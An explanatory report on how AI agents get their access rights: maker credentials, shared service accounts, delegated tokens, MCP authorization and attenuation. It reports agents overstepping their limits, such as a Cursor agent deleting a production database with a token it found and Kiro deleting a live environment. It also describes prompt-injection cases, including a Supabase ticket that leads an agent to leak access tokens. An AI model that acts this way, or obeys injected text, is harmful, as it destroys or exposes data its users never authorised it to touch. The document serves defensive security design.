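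If Priya's company allows only end-user credentials, the change covers existing agents as well as new ones. Microsoft warns that every tool in the environment immediately starts to require the user's own sign-in. The rule also covers Power Automate flows (scripted sequences of steps that an agent can run as a tool) and blocks other stored credentials, such as API keys. The next time Tom starts a conversation and asks about parental leave, the agent may prompt him to sign in to the file store. The agent then has only Tom's access, which is still wider than the task needs.

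Blocking maker-provided credentials disrupts agents that work without a user. An agent that runs at six each morning to sort new expense claims has no user to sign in, so its tool calls fail. Microsoft states that once an administrator blocks these credentials, all agent triggers must involve an active user. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide on reshmee.netlify.app, describes maker-provided credentials as necessary for autonomous agents for the same reason, and advises makers to restrict such agents to well-defined, non-sensitive operations.

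Some agents that do have users may also fail. Microsoft lists no support for user authentication of tools in mobile apps or Azure Bot Service channels, so tools there that rely on a maker's sign-in would be unable to use the user's instead.

A company can limit the damage by separating its agents. The rule that blocks maker credentials applies to an environment, so administrators can turn it on in the environment for agents that staff talk to and run scheduled agents in another. The scheduled agents would still use their makers' rights, but fewer people could send them requests. Microsoft recommends blocking maker credentials in sensitive and production environments where makers share agents with others.

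Microsoft has also announced a way to run background agents on end-user credentials. It uses triggers that let a shared agent respond to events on behalf of a user who has consented by adopting the agent. A notice reposted by itelio, an IT services company, gave the preview date as 30 July 2026. The triggers would remove much of the reason for exempting autonomous agents from the block. An expense agent that serves the whole company and belongs to no particular user would still need another account.

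The release date of the block has moved several times. A notice reproduced in HandsOnTek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* scheduled general availability for 19 September 2025, and a later notice reposted by itelio changed this to 30 October 2025. According to Microsoft's release plan, the feature entered public preview on 3 September 2025 and was due for general availability in August 2026. Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), still listed the feature as "In development" on 2 July 2026. The last announced date, in another notice reposted by itelio, was 25 August 2026.

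That date has passed, but Microsoft missed two earlier dates for general release, so the announcement alone doesn't show that it met this one. Administrators can check whether the setting appears in their admin center. According to the notice, the block is off by default, so a company that has the feature still permits maker-provided credentials until someone turns the block on.

A narrower control would act when a maker tries to share an agent. Microsoft's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) describes a feature that detects agents relying on maker credentials and prevents their makers from sharing them. A notice reposted by itelio gave 24 July as the preview date, and Microsoft planned general availability for September 2026. Priya could presumably keep a private agent that ran overnight on her own sign-in, but she could not share it with Tom. This fits the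 problem more closely than a general block, because a maker's credentials give nobody extra access while only the maker can send the agent requests. But even a private agent may read text written by other people, such as incoming mail, which can influence the calls it makes.

### When the maker leaves or changes jobs

An agent that runs on its maker's credentials depends on one employee's account and may outlast that person's employment. Microsoft calls agents "orphaned agents" if their owners have left the organisation or their owners' accounts have been deactivated. According to Microsoft, these agents may continue to run, interact with users and access data with nobody responsible for them.

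Whether an orphaned agent can still use its maker's access depends on which accounts and keys the company disabled. If Priya leaves and the file store disables her account and rejects her tokens, the agent's calls to the store fail. Staff who use the agent every day will soon notice. But companies often connect agents to outside applications where the employee has a separate account, or where she supplied an API key that isn't tied to any person's account. Disabling her main account may not stop those credentials from working.

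Agents that nobody uses are harder to notice. Microsoft warns that users can still call a published agent after weeks of inactivity, and that a dormant action with maker authentication may trigger operations the caller could not perform alone. Administrators can find such agents in the Power Platform inventory, which lists owners and usage, or with ready-made search queries in Microsoft Defender. Microsoft advises administrators to quarantine an orphaned agent while they decide whether to delete it or assign a new owner. A new owner who reconnects the tools under their own sign-in will change what the agent can reach, which may increase the risk.

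A maker who changes jobs inside the company creates a less visible problem. Suppose Priya moves to finance. The company adds her to groups that can read 900 finance files but forgets to remove her from the human resources groups. Her agent can now read 4,900 files, and Tom can ask it about the finance files on her first day in the new job.

Her account is still active, so the agent is not an orphan by Microsoft's definition, and a search for agents whose owners have disabled accounts will not find it. If the company does remove her old rights, the agent may lose access to some of the policy files and give incomplete answers. The staff who manage group memberships have no reason to know that an agent depends on those memberships. A company that uses maker-provided credentials should review a maker's agents whenever her job changes, as well as when she leaves.

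### Run-as settings on other platforms

Other agent platforms also make builders decide whose rights an agent uses. As of 2025, Salesforce's Agentforce ran agents for employees as the signed-in employee, and ran customer-facing service agents as a dedicated agent user with permissions assigned by an administrator. ServiceNow agents could run as either the user who invoked them or a separate AI user. Both platforms usually offered an account created for the agent as the alternative to the user's own rights, whereas Copilot Studio offers the maker's personal sign-in.

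A dedicated account would prevent the problem with Priya's move to finance, because the agent's rights would stay the same when her role changed. But if an administrator gave the account more access than Tom has, he could still use the agent to reach files he cannot open himself.

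## Agents that run on a service account

Some agents, such as the expense agent that sorts claims at six each morning, can use a service account instead of a person's sign-in. Somebody has to choose the account's rights, but often nobody has done so for that particular agent. The platform may attach an account whose rights its vendor set for agents in general, or a team may give the agent an account or key that the team already had for another program.

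Glean's *Set up GCP Storage service credential* describes how an agent built with Glean, a workplace search product, can use Google's cloud storage as a service account rather than on behalf of a user. Glean issues short-lived tokens, so nobody has to upload a permanent key. The short lifetime limits how long a leaked token is useful, but it doesn't change which files the account can open.

### The default account on Vertex AI

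Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI models and agents. Developers deploy agents to its Agent Engine, which Google had renamed Agent Runtime by June 2026. A deployed agent needs an account to write logs, call a model and read data. If the developer doesn't choose one, the agent uses a *service agent*, Google's term for a service account that Google manages so that one of its services can work with a customer's resources. A service agent is not an AI agent, so "default account" is a clearer name.

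The default account belongs to a project, the container in which a Google Cloud customer keeps storage, databases and programs. All agents in the project share this account unless someone has assigned them another. Its permissions come from a predefined role, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that such roles "often contain more permissions than you need".

Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, tested what this account could reach. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) dates the disclosure to 31 March 2026. As Unit 42's *Double Agents* explains, the researchers deployed an agent of their own, took control of its default account and tried out the account's rights. They reached data in three places:

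- In the customer's project, they could list and read everything in every Cloud Storage bucket, which is Google's name for a storage container.
- In Google's own software repositories, they could download private packages that make up the agent service, and they could see the names of others they hadn't known about.
- In the Google-managed project where the agent ran, they could read deployment files. One of these named a restricted internal bucket, which they tried to open and could not.

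The account's access to the customer's buckets matters most here. An agent that converts currencies doesn't need stored contracts, but its account could read them. The agent could not read them through its currency tool, because *T*(*t*), the set of operations the tool can request, contains no file reads. However, tools on this platform are Python code, and anyone who can change that code can make it request other operations. A developer who deploys a ready-made agent written by a stranger takes the same risk. When an agent's tools are code, it is therefore safer to judge the worst case by the account's rights than by the list of tools.

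Unit 42 built the malicious agent itself and reports no attack on a customer, and Palo Alto Networks sells products that address the problem. Unit 42's finding about customer data is still credible, because Google had documented similar access. Google Cloud's Japanese guide to Vertex AI access control, *IAM を使用した Vertex AI のアクセス制御*, stated in July 2025 that the platform's service agents have read-only access to all of the project's data in Cloud Storage and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

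### Wide scopes and wide roles

The default account's OAuth scopes were even wider. According to Unit 42, they covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. But a call to these services also needs a matching permission for the account, which Google doesn't grant by default, so the agent could not read anybody's mail.

Unit 42 still regards the scopes as a weakness, because they leave the account's permissions as the only effective check. If an administrator later gave the account access to a Drive folder, the scopes would not stop any agent in the project from using that folder.

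Two months earlier, researchers at XM Cyber, another security vendor, had found the opposite combination on the same platform. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) examined Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads machine-learning work over many computers. Its default service account had a role that included permission to create access tokens for other service accounts, but the scopes on the account's own token blocked this. The scopes did allow reading and writing in storage buckets, logs and BigQuery.

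A reviewer would overstate the access of an agent on Agent Engine by checking only its scopes, and that of the Ray account by checking only its roles.

Shparaga and Hasson focused mainly on who could obtain these rights. On Ray, a person with the read-only "Viewer" role could take over the default account and then change data. On Agent Engine, a person with permission to update a deployed agent could gain the rights of its default account, which could, among other things, read all chat sessions, agents' stored memories and the storage buckets. An administrator who lets a contractor maintain one agent may not realise that the contractor can also read the project's files and other agents' conversations.

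### Google's response

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended" and passed their report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. After hearing from Unit 42, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources. It also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Google confirmed that other controls prevent the default account from altering the software packages it could download, so the account can't be used to tamper with software that other customers run.

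Google's main advice to customers was to replace the default account with a service account of their own, on which they can grant only the permissions the agent needs. It did not make this the default. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* gave developers three options:

| Option | Agents that use it | Rights at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Default service agent | Every agent in the project without another account | A predefined role, which included reading all storage buckets when Unit 42 tested it |
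| Custom service account | Those the customer assigns to it | The roles the customer grants |
| Agent identity | One agent | Logging, calling models, and the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes |

In November 2025, Google Cloud's *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine* advised customers to use the agent identity only in test environments. Google Cloud has recommended it since at least April 2026, though it still labelled it a preview that month. The label was gone by June. Companies that put agents into production before then had good reason to choose a service account, and some of those agents presumably still run on one.

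An agent with its own account can still have broad access, as Amazon's cloud, AWS, shows. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the starter toolkit for the AgentCore platform creates a role for an agent if the developer doesn't specify one. The toolkit bases the role's name on the agent's name, so agents with different names get different roles. The policy that AWS publishes for such a role lets an agent download any software package stored in the account's region and write to the logs of any other agent there. Unit 42 criticised the toolkit for granting privileges across the whole AWS account instead of on individual resources. AWS advises developers to narrow the role's permissions before production, and it now recommends a newer tool for new projects.

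### How a shared account gains rights

The vendor chooses a default account's initial permissions, and customers then add to them. In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's forum, the developer oumaima described an agent that needed to start a workflow in another Google service. The service refused the call, and oumaima couldn't tell which account the agent was using. Another user suggested granting the missing permission to the default account. Google Cloud gives the same general procedure for agents that need more than the default permissions.

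The procedure gives one agent the access it needs by widening the access of every other agent on the account. Suppose Priya's company runs three agents on one service account, each with a general tool for reading files. The first needs the 40 policy files, the second needs 300 invoices and the third needs 200 contracts. The account must be able to read all 540 files, so the policy agent can read 500 files it doesn't need, even though every grant was necessary for some agent. If the company adds a fourth agent that needs 900 personnel files, the policy agent's excess rises to 1,400 files, although the company hasn't changed that agent.

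An account's permissions can also grow when only one agent uses it. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the agent at first only looks for problems. The team later wants the agent to fix what it finds, and grants it broader permissions than it needs without redesigning the role. Microsoft adds that temporary access with no expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

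### A database key that bypasses row-level rules

Teams that give an agent an existing key may not know everything the key can do. Supabase, a database hosting service, offers *row-level security*, which lets developers write rules that control access to each row, so that a customer who opens the support page sees only her own tickets. The rules do not apply to Supabase's `service_role` account, which exists for programs that need every row. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* notes that Supabase's documentation describes this exemption as intended.

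In July 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) drew attention to a demonstration by the AI security firm General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor, a coding agent, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, using `service_role`. One of the tickets contains instructions from an attacker, and the agent follows them. According to Pomerium, the agent reads a private table of access tokens and copies the contents into the support thread, where the attacker can see them. The attacker's own account could not have read that table.

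Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that the rules "remain fully enforced", but acknowledged that the server was operating with higher privileges in this case. Both statements are correct, because the database still applied the rules to every account they cover, but the agent was using an account they do not cover. A reviewer who found every rule correct would still not know what this agent could read. Supabase said no customer had reported a leak through MCP, so the case shows what the key permits but is not evidence that anyone has lost data this way.

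Supabase already offered a read-only mode and a mode that limits the agent to one project. Neither restricts which rows the agent can read within the project, so an agent with both modes on can still read the tickets and the private tokens if they are in the same database. Supabase advises customers never to connect agents to production data. It also announced plans for a server that would apply customers' existing row rules, and for tokens limited to particular tools and data.

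### An API token made for one purpose

PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that a Cursor agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database, which was hosted on Railway, while working on a task in a test environment. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database.

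PocketOS's founder, Crane, had created the token only to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes him as saying Railway did not warn him that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. Railway largely accepts this. Abdelwahab writes that the token had access to everything in the account and that Railway's token page did not make the choice of scope obvious.

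Railway did offer narrower tokens, for one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment. These limits determine where a token works, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe any of them as limiting what it can do there. He mentions detailed permissions only for third-party applications that connect through OAuth. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects. But if the domains belonged to the production environment, a token that could change them might still have been able to delete the database.

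Nothing in the token limited its use to the purpose Crane created it for. The agent's own settings may not have mentioned Railway, since the agent gained access by finding the token in a file. The formula for effective access leaves out this indirect route.

Railway recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway also changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as they already did in its dashboard. The delay makes a mistake easier to undo, but a token with account-wide access can still request the same deletions.

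### The case for sharing an account

Teams have sensible reasons to run several agents on one service account. The agents can work at night without a user, and they don't stop when an employee leaves the company. Administrators have only one set of rights to maintain, and in an emergency they can stop all the agents by disabling one account.

A *dedicated* service account, which only one agent uses, has the first two advantages too, because it also works at night and after staff changes. Sharing an account does reduce administrative work, but platforms can provide most of that saving without sharing. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains how to grant common permissions, such as logging and access to models, to all agent identities in a project at once. Administrators then grant access to data separately for each agent. They can also write one policy that denies certain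 operations to every agent identity in the organisation.

Disabling a shared account is simple, but it stops the working agents along with the faulty one, so a company that depends on them may hesitate to do it. Access is harder to revoke if the agents share a key, because teams may have copied it into several places. Microsoft warns that shared secrets make revocation "slow and incomplete" and erase accountability. If each agent has its own account, administrators can stop one and leave the rest running.

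Dedicated accounts also make it possible to trace an action to a specific agent. If three agents share an account and one deletes a file, the storage log records only the account. When each agent has its own identity, the log records the agent, although Google Cloud notes that it doesn't record a user when the agent acts on its own authority.

Google also protects its agent identities against theft. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity*, developers cannot create permanent keys for them, and other accounts cannot impersonate them. By default, Google also rejects an agent's token if someone uses it outside the environment where the agent runs. Malicious code inside that environment could still use the agent's rights, but it would get only the rights granted to that one agent.

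These benefits depend on someone keeping the dedicated account's permissions narrow. AWS recommends generating a policy from the agent's logged calls and setting a permissions boundary on its role. Past calls don't show everything the agent will need, because new questions may require files it has never used. A strict policy will therefore sometimes block legitimate work, and a team that responds by granting a broad role will lose those benefits.

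### What a dedicated account leaves open

Suppose Priya's company builds another agent to answer questions about pay. The company has 300 employees, and a separate payroll system holds 12 payslips for each, 3,600 in all. The agent has a dedicated account that can read payslips and nothing else. Any employee may ask a question, so the account needs access to all 3,600.

Relative to the agent's job, this account has no excess access, because the agent needs all of it to serve everyone. But Tom is entitled to see only his own 12 payslips, so when he asks, the agent has access to 3,588 that he is not allowed to read. If it opened a colleague's payslip to answer him, the log would correctly record that the payroll agent had opened it, and an administrator could switch the agent off within minutes, but Tom would already have the answer.

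The company therefore has to check the requester as well as the agent. Descope, which sells identity software for agents, says that with Google's agent identities, the customer's application still has to decide what an agent may do for each user. Microsoft advises every service that receives a call to check roles and scopes again rather than trust the agent's platform. For the payroll system, that check helps only if the call identifies Tom, because the agent itself is allowed to read every payslip.

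One remedy is to let the agent use only the rights that Tom also has. Another is to have the platform fill in the employee number from Tom's verified sign-in instead of letting the model choose it. The account could still read 3,600 payslips, but the tool could request only Tom's 12. The second remedy works only if the agent has no other tool that lets the model choose the employee number.

The same problem occurs without AI when a company serves many customers through one service account. Tenable's *Wayward Sheriffs and Confused Deputies* describes a vendor whose software signs in to its customers' Google Cloud projects. An attacker who registers as a customer and enters another company's account name could get the vendor's software to fetch that company's data. Tenable's suggested fixes include a separate account for each customer and a check that the customer making the request is the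 one who set up the access.

Separate accounts suit agents whose users fall into a few groups with the same rights. Priya's company could run one policy agent for managers and another for all other staff, each with its own account. For payslips, the company would need 300 accounts, so using each employee's own sign-in would be simpler.

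## Access delegated by a user or by another agent

The payroll agent's own account can read all 3,600 payslips, so the company needs another way to limit Tom to his 12. It can have the agent call the payroll system with a token that carries Tom's rights. The token may also identify the agent. The agent may pass some of Tom's rights on to another agent.

### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. In *impersonation*, the program gets a token that identifies only the user. If an agent uses such a token to request a payslip for Tom, the payroll system cannot distinguish the request from one made by Tom himself. In *delegation*, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both Tom and the agent that represents him.

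An agent can have the same effective access with an impersonation token as with a delegation token. The authorization server can restrict an impersonation token to a few scopes or a single use, and it can issue a delegation token with all of Tom's permissions. But if the token identifies the agent, the application can apply a separate rule to that agent. The file store could let Tom read 600 files but his agent only 40 of them, and its log could record which of the two opened a file. An impersonation token may contain an identifier for the software that requested it, but one agent platform may run many agents under the same identifier.

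Microsoft's term "delegated permission" doesn't settle which kind of token an agent has. It means only that the user's rights limit the call.

### Exchanging one token for another

When Tom signs in to the agent, he gets a token meant for the agent, so the file store should not accept it. The agent therefore exchanges it for a token that the file store will accept. Developers call this an on-behalf-of exchange, and RFC 8693 standardises it.

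1. Tom sends his question to the agent, together with his token.
2. The agent sends Tom's token to the authorization server as the *subject token*, which identifies the person it is acting for. It adds a token of its own as the *actor token* and specifies that it wants to read files in the file store.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Tom. Tom's token can help here by listing who may do so, in a field called `may_act`.
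4. The authorization server issues a new token for the file store. In one of the standard's examples, the new token expires after a minute.
5. The agent sends the new token with its request, and the file store checks the scope and Tom's rights.

The new token might contain the following fields, along with its issuer and expiry time:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "sub": "tom@example.com",
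  "scope": "files.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "policy-agent"
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) is Tom, whose rights the file store looks up. The `act` (actor) field identifies the agent, and `aud` (audience) is the service that should accept the token. Without the `act` field, this would be an impersonation token.

The actor token is optional in a token exchange, and an exchange without one can only produce impersonation. Even when the agent sends one, the authorization server decides whether to include the actor in the token it issues. A reviewer who is told that an agent uses token exchange should therefore check whether a token the agent has received names the actor.

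The standard also leaves it to the authorization server to set how much access the new token grants. Jones and colleagues suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but they don't require the new token to grant less access than the original. Cancelling Tom's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one either, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them.

Applications may also interpret the actor field differently. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an actor across token types or to classify what kind of entity it is. The file store might receive `policy-agent` in that field and have no reliable way to determine whether it is an AI agent or an ordinary program.

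### Where a token works and what it covers

The audience field restricts a token to a particular service. If someone sends Tom's file-store token to the payroll system, the payroll system should refuse it, even if both systems have a scope called `read`.

A client can request one token for several services, but every scope then applies at every service. An agent that needs only to read payslips and edit files would also be requesting permission to edit payslips, unless it requested a separate token for each service.

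Neither the audience nor the scope identifies the 40 policy files, but Rich Authorization Requests, the structured format in RFC 9396, can name the policy folder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a problem that this format doesn't solve. A user who asks an agent to sort some support tickets has described a goal, and somebody still has to work out which operations, tickets and recipients the goal includes. If that list is wrong, the application can enforce it exactly and still allow too much.

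### Why the Model Context Protocol forbids token passthrough

Suppose Tom's agent reaches the file store through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The protocol forbids the server from accepting whatever token the agent sends and forwarding it to the file store, although that would be the easiest design. The protocol's documentation calls this *token passthrough*.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists several risks of a server forwarding tokens without checking them. The server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and a file store that receives the forwarded requests may log them under the wrong source. Clients may bypass limits the server is supposed to enforce, such as request caps. Someone with a stolen token could also use the server to extract data.

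The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to name the server they want a token for, which ties the token to that server. If that server calls another service, it must use a second token issued by that service's authorization server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the new version as a security-hardening release that makes fixes for confusion over which server a token is meant for mandatory.

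The ban on token passthrough doesn't specify whose rights the second token must carry. The MCP server could comply by exchanging Tom's token for one that still identifies him, which would let him reach 600 files. It could also comply by signing in to the file store as itself, with an application permission that covers all 10,000 files.

The ban is older than the current version. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, a blog post about the June 2025 version, peteski22 (2025) argues that the ban pushed developers towards fixed keys because the protocol offered no standard way to get the second credential. The post's examples include Grafana's MCP server, which takes a service account token from its settings, and Stripe's, which takes a secret key. These examples are set-up instructions, so they don't show how many companies share such a server among staff. Where a company does share one, everyone who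 uses it gets the access of the same key.

### Can a delegated agent do only what its user can do?

The main argument for delegation is that it closes the gap between an agent's settings and its access, because the agent can do only what its user could do anyway. This is correct if the agent's access is compared with the requester's own rights and the application checks those rights on every call. However, Tom's agent can still access 560 more files than its task requires, and for some users the excess is much larger.

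Suppose Lena administers the file store and can read, edit and delete all 10,000 files. She connects an agent with tools for all three operations and asks it to look for contradictions among the 40 policy files. The agent's effective access covers 30,000 pairs of operation and file, all within Lena's rights, but the task needs only the 40 pairs for reading the policy files. If the agent makes a mistake, it could delete any of the 10,000 files.

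A user's rights may also include access that nobody meant to give. Suppose a manager once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company instead of the personnel team. The spreadsheet is one of the 600 files Tom can open, but he doesn't know it exists. When he asks the agent what people in his department earn, it searches everything he can open, finds the spreadsheet and answers. The file store applied his rights correctly. An ordinary search could have turned up the same file, but an agent makes this more likely because Tom doesn't need to know the file's name or the right keyword. The company has to fix the file's sharing settings, since any agent that uses Tom's rights will inherit the error.

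Companies also limit what people do in ways that the application doesn't enforce. An engineer may have permission to delete a production system but be expected to ask a colleague first. If that rule exists only in a written procedure, or on a screen that only people use, it won't stop an agent that calls the application directly. For example, before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours in its dashboard but not in its API.

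### The Kiro outage of December 2025

An outage at AWS shows how much damage an agent can do within its user's rights. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro deleted the environment and recreated it, causing a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending.

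Amazon blamed "user error - specifically misconfigured access controls - not AI". It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its two regions in mainland China, but Clubic's *Problème IA ou humain ?* reports that the event affected both regions.

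Amazon and the Financial Times's sources disagree about the cause of the outage, but their accounts of the permissions are compatible. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineer's permissions were wide enough to delete the environment, so Kiro, one of those tools, could delete it too. As Amazon points out, a person with those permissions could have done the same, so limiting an agent to its user's permissions would not have prevented the outage.

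It is less clear whether Kiro bypassed an approval meant for people. The Decoder reports that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. But AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access only after the incidents, and Clubic writes that no such rule existed in December. Kiro may have been covered by an exception, or there may have been no binding rule. Clubic also reports that nobody approved the deletion at the time, which would mean that Kiro's default request for authorisation was switched off or did not cover this step. Amazon's post-mortem was internal, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

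### Giving an agent less than its user

One response is to give agents fewer rights than the people they work for. A user's rights cover a whole job, but an agent usually needs only some of them. An agent may also act on instructions that strangers have hidden in the text it reads. Surapani and colleagues propose limiting which tools the agent can see, which objects and recipients a call may name, how much data returns to the model, and what the agent may pass on to others.

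They also suggest matching the checks to the risk. An agent could do low-risk reads with a narrowly scoped token, and those reads would be logged. For medium-risk operations, the application would check both the agent and the user. A person would have to approve payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions again.

An agent with less access than its user will sometimes refuse work the user is entitled to do. If Tom's agent can read only the 40 policy files, it cannot tell him why the company rejected his expense claim, although he can open the claim himself. He will probably see that as a fault. The agent could ask him for approval each time, but Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants, which bring the excess access back. They recommend judging any such system by its wrongful refusals and the burden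 on users as well as by the attacks it stops.

It therefore makes sense to be strictest about operations that are hard to undo. Lena's agent could read all 10,000 files but need her approval to delete one. She would lose little time, and the agent would have to ask her before making a mistake like Kiro's. Refusing Tom's agent access to his own expense claim would protect much less.

Such a rule is easier to enforce with delegation than with impersonation. If the token identifies only Lena, the file store cannot apply different rules to her and her agent. The company would have to rely on the token's scopes or on the agent platform to tell them apart.

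### When one agent delegates to another

Delegation often involves more than a user and one agent. A typical MCP deployment may connect a user, a host program, and several clients and servers (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). An agent may also give part of its task to a second agent, which then needs its own access.

Surapani and colleagues construct an example to show how a limit can be lost when one agent delegates to another. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains an outsider's request for a payment. The coordinating agent passes this request to a finance agent without the read-only limit. The finance agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm which program called it, but it cannot detect that the request came from an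 email and exceeded what the user had authorised.

A problem arises when an agent that reads mail can cause an agent that pays invoices to use a right that the user never gave to either of them for the task. The settings of both agents could still look reasonable in a review.

Token exchange can record such a chain without preventing the payment. When the finance agent exchanges a token it has received, the authorization server can list the finance agent as the current actor and nest the coordinating agent inside that entry as an earlier actor. But under RFC 8693, by Jones and colleagues, earlier actors are "informational only". The payment service must base its decision on the current actor and the token's top-level fields, so it may log the coordinating agent's part but not refuse the payment because of it. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a draft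 standard from June 2026, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues say that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking the whole chain, and they propose six formats for doing so.

*Attenuation* would stop the payment. It means that each hand-over may narrow authority, for example by operation, object or time, but may never widen it. If *A*(*n*) is the set of (operation, object) pairs passed on at step *n*, then:

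*A*(*n* + 1) ⊆ *A*(*n*)

Tom could delegate read access to 40 of his 600 files to the policy agent, which could delegate read access to one of those 40 to a translation agent. The translation agent could not get a second file by asking for it. In the invoice example, the user grants permission to read invoices but not to make payments, so no later agent could get permission to make a payment from that grant.

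Attenuation limits only the authority passed along the chain. If the finance agent also has a service account that can make payments, its effective access combines the permissions of both credentials, so it can still pay. To prevent this, the company would have to remove the agent's access to that account or make the payment service require a token that traces back to the user's grant.

Some token formats have attenuation built in. Anyone who holds a *macaroon*, a type of token that Google researchers and others proposed in 2014, can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them. The service that receives the token must be able to check the restrictions, so a macaroon limited to "invoices from March" is useful only if the mail system can identify those messages.

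### What existing standards and frameworks provide

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examine how far existing software meets eight requirements for passing authority between agents. They assume an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the surrounding system still keeps the agent within its delegated authority.

They tested LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. For the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the other standards, they relied on their own reading of the specifications. The table gives their ratings for the frameworks' defaults and for some of the standards. SPIFFE is a standard that gives each program a cryptographic identity.

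| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP | Token exchange | Macaroons | SPIFFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person's grant | None | Partial | Full | Full | Partial |
| Each step can only narrow authority | None | None | Partial | Full | None |
| A token works only for the program it was issued to | None | Partial | None | Partial | Full |
| Tokens are short-lived | None | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
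| Keys change automatically | None | None or partial | None | None | Full |
| Cancelled authority stops working promptly | None | None or partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | None | None or partial | Partial | None | None |
| Something other than the model decides on access | None | Partial | None | Full | None |

None of the nine standards assessed in the paper meets all eight requirements. The three frameworks meet none by default, but they aren't presented as authorization systems, and a developer can add the missing checks. MCP has three uncertain entries because two of the paper's tables rate it differently.

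Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that some of their ratings are open to dispute. They give token exchange full marks for tracing authority to a person, although RFC 8693 makes it optional for the authorization server to record the actor. The ratings also describe what specifications offer, which companies may not use. The paper cites Zhou and colleagues, who measured 7,973 live MCP servers and found that more than 40% exposed tools with no authentication.

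Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that checks every tool call outside the model and issues a narrower token at each hand-over. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker, exactly the actions in its delegated task.

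That result follows largely from the design, because the broker allows only what is on the task's list. The researchers built both systems and used no live model, and their company sells a product for this purpose. The simulation shows that, with attenuation, a compromised agent's reach depends on the size of its task, not the size of the company's systems. But each simulated task came with a list of permitted actions, while a real user makes a request such as "summarise the invoices". If the list drawn up from that request includes payments, the broker will allow them.

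## The confused deputy

Tom can use Priya's agent to read files that he doesn't have permission to open himself. Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it. The term is much older than language models and comes from an accident with a compiler.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

In *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had installed a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license",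 which let it write to any file in its own directory.

The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging text replaced the billing records.

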